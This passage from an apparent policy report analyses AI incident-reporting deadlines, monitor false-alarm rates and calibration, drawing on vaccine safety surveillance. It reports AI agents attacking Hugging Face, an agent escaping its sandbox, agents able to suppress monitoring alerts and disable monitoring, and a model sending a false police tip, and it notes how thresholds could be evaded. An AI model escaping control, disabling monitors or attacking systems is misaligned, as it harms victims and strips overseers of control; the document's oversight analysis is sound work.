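OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and decided that it did not justify stopping the evaluation. The table counts each time limit from that alert and from OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, to show how much the reporting deadlines depend on the starting point. The comparison assumes that every rule was in force and covered the event.

| Rule | Time limit | Report due if the 27 June alert counts | Report due if time runs from 21 July |
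|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 24 July |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July | 26 July |
| Moran's bill | 7 days | 4 July | 28 July |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 12 July | 5 August |

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins on 9 July. Under the three shorter limits, a report triggered by the alert would have reached an authority before then. Under SB 53, it could have arrived while the agents were still active. If the limits ran from the announcement instead, every report would have come after the attack ended.

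The table also shows why the length of the time limit is not the main problem. On 27 June there was no breach of Hugging Face to report, so a rule based on harm would not have required a report, even with a one-hour limit. A rule based on conduct could have applied, but only if OpenAI had recognised what the agents were doing. The same is true of the alert that newer monitors raised when OpenAI replayed the incident.

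Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a false-alarm rate or a standard of detection, such as a minimum share of real misbehaviour that a monitor must catch. Published descriptions of the RAISE Act, the NIST practices and Moran's bill do not mention either requirement, although researchers have proposed numerical thresholds for such rules. The same legal tests therefore apply whether a developer's monitor flags one benign session in a hundred or one in a million.

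Phrases such as "reasonable likelihood" and "reasonable belief" concern the probability that something happened. After an alarm, that probability depends on how common misbehaviour is as well as on the monitor's error rates. For example, if a monitoring system flags 0.2% of benign sessions and catches 73% of bad ones, 0.7% of its alarms are real in ordinary traffic with 20 bad sessions in a million, compared with 79% in security tests where 1% of sessions are bad. The same alarm might therefore support a reasonable belief in the tests but not in ordinary traffic.

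Reporting deadlines that start at discovery also give more time to developers with weaker monitoring. For example, Hoefer reports that a model sent Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day limit that started at detection, even though the police complained of a delay of about two months. A developer with a weak monitor, or none, could comply with such a limit for years without reporting anything.

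The moment of discovery can be unclear even after an alarm. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but did not stop the run for another two hours. This appears to be the September case in which, by OpenAI's account, a person began reviewing the alert almost at once. Both accounts can be true, because a person could have begun reviewing the alert while the run continued. The two-hour gap hardly matters for a 15-day limit, but it does matter for a demand to report immediately.

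### Criticism and replies

The breach prompted the research organisation GovAI to examine the incident reporting rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, argues that these rules do not reliably lead to reports, independent investigations or lessons for other developers. California's rule did not require a report of the breach. The EU received one, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the results with the rest of the industry.

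The outside review of the breach shows why GovAI wants investigations to be mandatory. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. The review therefore left open what OpenAI knew and when, which would determine the start of any time limit that runs from discovery.

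GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and follow-up to check that developers fix the failures. These changes would bring the events that must be reported closer to those that monitors can detect, but would also make false alarms more important. A near miss may appear only in the developer's logs, without the victim who can usually confirm actual harm, so what regulators hear about would depend on the developer's own standard of review.

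Cal OES defended the current threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the law leaves "gaping holes", because a very significant cyberattack might still cause less than $1 billion in damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

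Developers have shown some support for change. At the hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic asked whether to lower the threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, has since asked the state to strengthen it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes the proposal in more detail and questions whether the earlier opposition was ever explicit, since the company's 2025 letter to Newsom did not name the bill. OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security controls and expose confidential information. More monitoring would produce more alarms, and the law would still need to specify which of them must be reported.

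On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under other laws, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the 80 incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

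The lawsuit also illustrates a risk Hoefer describes, that a detailed incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Commission tries to reduce this risk by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports. This protection would matter most for unconfirmed alarms, where a developer that reports promptly may later find that nothing happened.

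## Statistical thresholds in reporting rules: AI proposals and vaccine safety

Current reporting laws let each developer decide how sensitive its monitor is and how many false alarms to accept. Several research groups have proposed rules for these choices. US vaccine monitoring already uses a fixed statistical threshold. Officials investigate when a result crosses it, but they do not treat the result as proof of harm.

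### Documented error rates

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines for monitoring AI systems after release. Developers would document how many false positives and false negatives they tolerate, and record how many occur. They would recalibrate thresholds on a schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after a model update, a change to safety filters or a large shift in traffic. Rules that suppress alerts would have to be open to audit, and could not hide alerts for high-severity categories or new types of anomaly.

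The guidelines contain no numbers, so a developer could comply by documenting a very high tolerance for missed incidents. Missed incidents are also hard to count, because the monitor does not flag them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Their template for incident reports has fields for the dates the incident started, was detected and ended, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. It also covers the harm and its suspected causes. It has no field for the monitor's error rates, so an authority could not tell from a report whether the developer had kept to its documented tolerances.

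Any number written into a rule would need revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls policy thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to update both their values and the quantities they measure. Its examples are computing power and user numbers, but the advice also applies to the false-alarm rate α, because a rate that suits short chats may be useless for agents that work for days.

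### Escalation criteria tested on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) asked whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they built a framework of eight criteria and used it to classify ten incidents as "escalate" (the incident needs international coordination), "alert" (authorities should share information) or "discard".

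The first step in the framework is to determine whether AI was a cause. A short list of events, including help with chemical or biological weapons, theft of model weights and loss of the developer's control, then leads to immediate escalation even without confirmed harm. Later criteria cover shared root causes, severity on a five-level scale, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. For each incident, the researchers asked which criterion would have triggered escalation and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the result would change.

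The framework escalated five incidents, classed two as alerts and discarded three. It immediately escalated a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Non-consensual sexualised images from the chatbot Grok were a harder case because each image scored only moderate severity, although users made about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The framework escalated the case by grouping the images under one root cause. Yet Gomez and colleagues report that, on quantified scales, the case did not reach the required severity level in any single category of harm, so its escalation seems to have depended on judgement.

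OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The framework discarded this case because the AI had not caused the shooting. Criteria based on what the AI caused can therefore miss a failure to act on an alarm.

All ten cases had already attracted attention as incidents or alleged incidents. The exercise could therefore reveal misses, but not how often the criteria would escalate harmless events (the false-alarm rate). Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have classified the incidents differently.

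Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 for mostly waiting until harm has occurred and for assessing incidents one at a time. Both laws are also written for discrete events, while some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by the presence of such users would always be active. Gomez and colleagues would instead require a report when the rate, severity or distribution of harm rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses against a baseline. They warn that without agreed categories and baselines, each developer would in effect set its own.

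### Sequential tests on incoming reports

A regulator that receives reports from the public could test for such changes itself. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method to find groups that a system harms more often than average. It flags a group once there is enough evidence that the group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where β is a chosen factor.

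One version of the test uses the betting argument behind e-values. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test checks whether the group sends more than 20% of reports. The evidence starts at 1. With the largest stake the method allows, each report from the group multiplies it by 1.8 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share is 20%, the factor averages 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false flag no matter how many reports arrive.

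A regulator that tests 20 groups at a total error rate of 5% needs an evidence value of 20/0.05 = 400 before it flags one. If a group actually sends half the reports, the evidence against it typically grows by 20% per report and reaches 400 after about 33 reports. A test of that group alone would need about 16 reports. Testing ten times as many groups would add only about 13 reports, so correcting for many groups requires few extra reports here. Dai and colleagues' method adjusts the stakes as reports arrive.

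They tried the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups, β = 2 and an error rate of 10%, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. This retrospective analysis had some benefit of hindsight because the researchers already knew which condition to examine, though doctors' case studies had raised suspicions in early 2021.

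A group can also send many reports because its members complain more readily. To account for this, Dai and colleagues assume that no group's ratio of reports to real harms is more than b times the average. Under that assumption, a flagged group's risk is at least β/b times the average, or at least 1.4 times when β = 1.75 and b = 1.25.

Nobody knows b in advance. In simulated reports about mortgage refusals, the harm of interest was the refusal of applicants in good financial health, but applicants in poor financial health were set to be the most likely to report. One group's ratio was then 2.7 times the average. At β = 1.6, a test with only approximate guarantees flagged groups whose real risk averaged just 1.05 times the norm. The betting test did much better, flagging groups whose real risk averaged 1.71 times the norm, but its formal guarantee covers only who reports, not who suffers harm.

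In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for collecting public reports about deployed AI systems, which would give regulators evidence that developers do not control. However, the reports need a denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix people's willingness to report, the scale of use and the rate of harm per use. In one public database, they found two recorded cases in 2024 of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm. For 2025, they estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases from only 12 database entries. Most of that increase must come from entries that summarise many cases, so it is weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

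### How US vaccine monitoring uses a threshold

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and large healthcare organisations, with electronic records on about 12.5 million people. In 2005 its team launched Rapid Cycle Analysis, which tests for side effects in near real time. The National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025) describes weekly tests, often using a sequential method designed for repeated testing as data accumulate. The report distinguishes "signal detection", which identifies a possible concern, from "signal evaluation", which examines whether the vaccine is the cause.

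For the COVID-19 boosters introduced in September 2022, the team monitored 23 outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and seizures. Klein, Donahue and Weintraub wrote the monitoring protocol, *Rapid Cycle Analysis (RCA) to monitor the safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (2022), before those boosters became available. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) reports that a one-sided p-value below 0.01 counted as a signal.

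The main analysis compared people in the first 21 days after a booster with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past theirs on the same calendar date. Everyone had chosen to be vaccinated, so the two groups differ less than vaccinated and unvaccinated people would. The analysis still assumes that days 22 to 42 show the normal rate of illness.

### The stroke signal of January 2023

Safety monitoring found a signal for ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked blood vessel) in people aged 65 and over who had the Pfizer-BioNTech booster. By 8 January 2023, there had been 130 strokes in the first three weeks after the booster and 92 in the next three. A rough check ignores the adjustments for age and other factors and assumes that each of the 222 strokes was equally likely to fall in either period. The expected number in the first period is then 111, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, so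 130 is about 2.5 standard deviations above it. The one-sided p-value is about 0.005, the same as the official figure.

On 13 January, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration said in a joint statement that the system had "met the statistical criteria to prompt additional investigation" (FDA, 2023). They recommended no change in vaccination. Medicare records, Veterans Affairs data, Pfizer's own database and monitoring in other countries had shown no similar signal.

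The investigators reviewed medical charts, tried other comparison groups and examined whether flu vaccines given on the same day affected the results. *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (Shimabukuro, 2023) reported the follow-up in April. The table gives rate ratios for the first three weeks, with 95% intervals, compared with days 22 to 42 unless stated otherwise.

| Analysis, people aged 65 and over | January 2023 | April 2023 |
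|---|---|---|
| Strokes in days 1–21 and days 22–42 | 130 and 92 | 158 and 145 |
| Main analysis | 1.47 (1.11–1.95) | 1.26 (0.99–1.60) |
| Compared with people who had no new booster | 1.07 (0.89–1.28) | 1.01 (0.86–1.19) |
| With a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine the same day | 2.00 (1.18–3.48) | 1.59 (0.99–2.61) |
| Without a flu vaccine the same day | 1.03 (0.72–1.49) | 1.08 (0.82–1.42) |

Most of the strokes were real, since chart review at one site confirmed 22 of 24. The comparison period, days 22 to 42, was more doubtful because boosted people then had only 0.76 times as many strokes as people without the new booster, which made the first three weeks look worse. By April the main analysis had shown no signal for ten weeks in a row. On 31 May the agencies said the evidence did not support the existence of a safety issue. The question about flu vaccines was harder to settle because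 the other monitoring systems had not examined them.

Some false signals are inevitable in such a system. Testing 23 outcomes for two vaccines in two age groups requires 92 tests. At a 1% error rate per test, harmless vaccines would produce roughly one false signal, and more if the 1% applies to each weekly check. The system produced one signal across all outcomes for these boosters. The expected number of false signals is a rough inference, since many outcomes are too rare to reach the threshold easily.

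The same kind of threshold also detects real side effects. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports that myocarditis after mRNA vaccines crossed the threshold in younger people, but heart attacks did not in any group.

Communication was a weakness. Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* notes that the stroke signal first appeared in late November, about seven weeks before the announcement. The public statement also left out how many strokes had occurred and how many people had been vaccinated. There were 130 strokes among about 550,000 vaccinated people, so the excess of 38, even if entirely real, would have meant about 7 extra strokes per 100,000.

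The comparison with AI has limits. According to a 2023 presentation by the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the method works best for serious, well-defined outcomes that begin soon after vaccination and have a code in medical records. There is no comparable code for an AI system deceiving its developer. Also, vaccine records are held by healthcare organisations rather than the manufacturer, whereas an AI developer usually controls both the monitor and the logs. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the resulting problem, in which developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it.

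### Interpreting an alarm count

A rule based on abnormal increases would compare the number of alarms with the number expected. The following example is an inference from the calibration results for conformal p-values and is not part of any published proposal.

Suppose a monitor with α = 0.001 scores a million benign sessions a week. It should raise about 1,000 alarms. If the sessions are independent and the true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. A week with 1,200 alarms would then be more than six standard deviations above the mean, and a regulator might reasonably suspect a wave of misbehaviour.

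But the true rate also depends on which sessions are in the calibration set. With 9,999 calibration sessions, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and under the Beta distribution the standard deviation of the true rate is about a third of the rate, so the expected count could easily be 700 or 1,300. The table combines both sources of variation.

| Calibration sessions | Standard deviation of the weekly count | Chance of 1,200 or more alarms from benign traffic |
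|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 318 | 24% |
| 99,999 | 105 | 3% |
| 999,999 | 45 | below 0.01% |

With 9,999 calibration sessions, 1,200 alarms could easily be due to chance. The count would have to reach about 1,900 for the probability of getting that many by chance alone to fall below 1%.

Comparing two weeks under the same threshold is more informative, because the calibration error affects both weeks equally. A rise from 1,000 alarms to 1,200 is more than four times the standard deviation of the difference, which is √(1,000 + 1,200) ≈ 47. But if alarms tend to come in batches of five from the same user, the standard deviation is about 105 and the rise is no longer remarkable.

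Even a clear rise could come from new benign users, and misbehaviour in only a few dozen sessions would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

### A duty to investigate

A law could require developers to investigate alarms, notify an authority of them, or disclose the threshold when they report an incident. None of the proposals above evaluates a calibrated threshold for any of these uses, so the following assessment is an inference from the statistics and the vaccine precedent.

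A duty to investigate is closest to vaccine practice, but the vaccine team had only one signal to examine, while the monitor in the example raises 1,000 false alarms a week. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about four full-time staff. A larger service would need automated review first, and the duty should then apply to the alarms that remain after the whole cascade.

A developer could reduce the work by choosing a stricter α. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and misbehaviour raises them by three standard deviations. Moving α from 0.001 to 0.0001 would cut false alarms by 90%, but power would fall from 46% to 24%. A rule that limited only the false-alarm rate would reward this choice, so the rule would also need to set a minimum power, measured on test cases that the developer did not select.

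Another way to reduce alarms is to fill the calibration set with authorised security tests, which score high and would raise the threshold for ordinary traffic. An auditor could notice this from the alarm counts. If the monitor in the example raised only 200 alarms in a million sessions, an honestly chosen calibration set of 9,999 would produce so few only about once in 20,000 cases. This check would miss a monitor that flags the expected number of sessions at random, which is another reason to test power.

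A developer might also avoid alarms by not monitoring. No threshold can prevent that, so a rule that requires developers to investigate alarms also needs to require them to monitor a stated share of traffic and specified high-risk workloads. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, which suggests that at least one large developer would accept part of this requirement.

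### A duty to notify

If every alarm went to a regulator, the example service would send about 1,000 false reports a week, far more than real ones when misbehaviour is rare. A developer could hide a serious case among the false reports and still comply fully.

Regulators can handle large numbers of weak reports if they have the staff. By April 2023, the US system that collects side-effect reports from doctors, manufacturers and patients had received 28,363 about the new boosters, 93% of them not serious. Among 252 preliminary reports of strokes or brief stroke-like attacks, reviewers had verified 149 and were still examining 34. Those reviewers could request medical records from hospitals, whereas an AI regulator with only a transcript and a score would depend on the developer for any other information.

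Automatic notification would also give developers more reason to monitor less closely. A developer with a sensitive monitor would file more reports, and perhaps face more lawsuits, than one with a poor monitor. Legal protection for early reports would help, but it would not reduce the number of reports.

Notification after review seems more workable. The developer would report any misbehaviour its staff confirm and any high-severity alarm they cannot resolve within a fixed time. Without the time limit, a developer could avoid reporting by leaving alarms unread. Repeated false alarms would take up the time of the developer's reviewers before they took up any of the regulator's.

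This still allows the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. That rule depends on a diagnosis, however, and a high suspicion score is not a diagnosis. A network log showing that an agent left its sandbox would be much closer to one.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue against letting counts trigger decisions at all. They compared media reports of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires, and concluded that statistical models of the media reports were inadequate on their own. They prefer panels of experts who use the statistics. The vaccine system suggests that thresholds and expert judgment can work together, since experts there must review a result when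 it crosses the threshold and then decide what it means.

### A figure disclosed in a report

Disclosure is the least demanding use of a calibrated threshold. When a developer reports an incident for a reason other than an alarm, it would also state how its monitor was performing and whether an alarm had preceded the incident. This would add only a few numbers to each report, a manageable amount. The developer could still choose its own α and calibration data, but the regulator would see those choices and could compare them across developers.

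The weakness of disclosure is that a developer that never finds an incident has no report in which to include the figures. Regular summaries would fill that gap and let a regulator compare successive periods under the same threshold. A threshold therefore seems most defensible when it triggers an investigation and is disclosed, with notification required only for what the investigation confirms or cannot resolve.

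### What a regulator would need to see

A statement that a monitor "raised an alarm at p = 0.001" is nearly impossible to interpret on its own. The following list is again an inference from the ways an alarm or alarm count can mislead.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit, number of units monitored and share of activity left out | Supplies the denominator and shows where misbehaviour could go unseen |
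| α, the date the developer fixed it and any later change | Shows whether the developer moved the threshold after seeing the scores |
| Size, source and age of the calibration set, and how staff checked it | Determines how uncertain the true false-alarm rate is and whether it fits current traffic |
| Model and monitor versions at calibration and at the alarm | Reveals whether an update has made the calibration obsolete |
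| Number of detectors and checks, and the rule that combines them | Shows whether α covers the whole system or only one part |
| Power on named kinds of misbehaviour, with the number of test cases | Shows what the absence of an alarm is worth |
| Alarms raised, suppressed, reviewed, confirmed and unresolved | Gives the share of past alarms that were real |
| Evidence from outside the monitor, such as network logs | Helps establish what happened in this case |

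The history of reviewed alarms is probably the most useful entry for judging a new alarm, if the earlier alarms came from similar traffic.

Some of this information would have to stay confidential, because an attacker who knew the threshold and the test cases could practise staying below the threshold and avoiding those cases. The regulator could receive the full record while the public saw the number of sessions, alarms and confirmed cases, basic counts of the kind missing from the stroke announcement.
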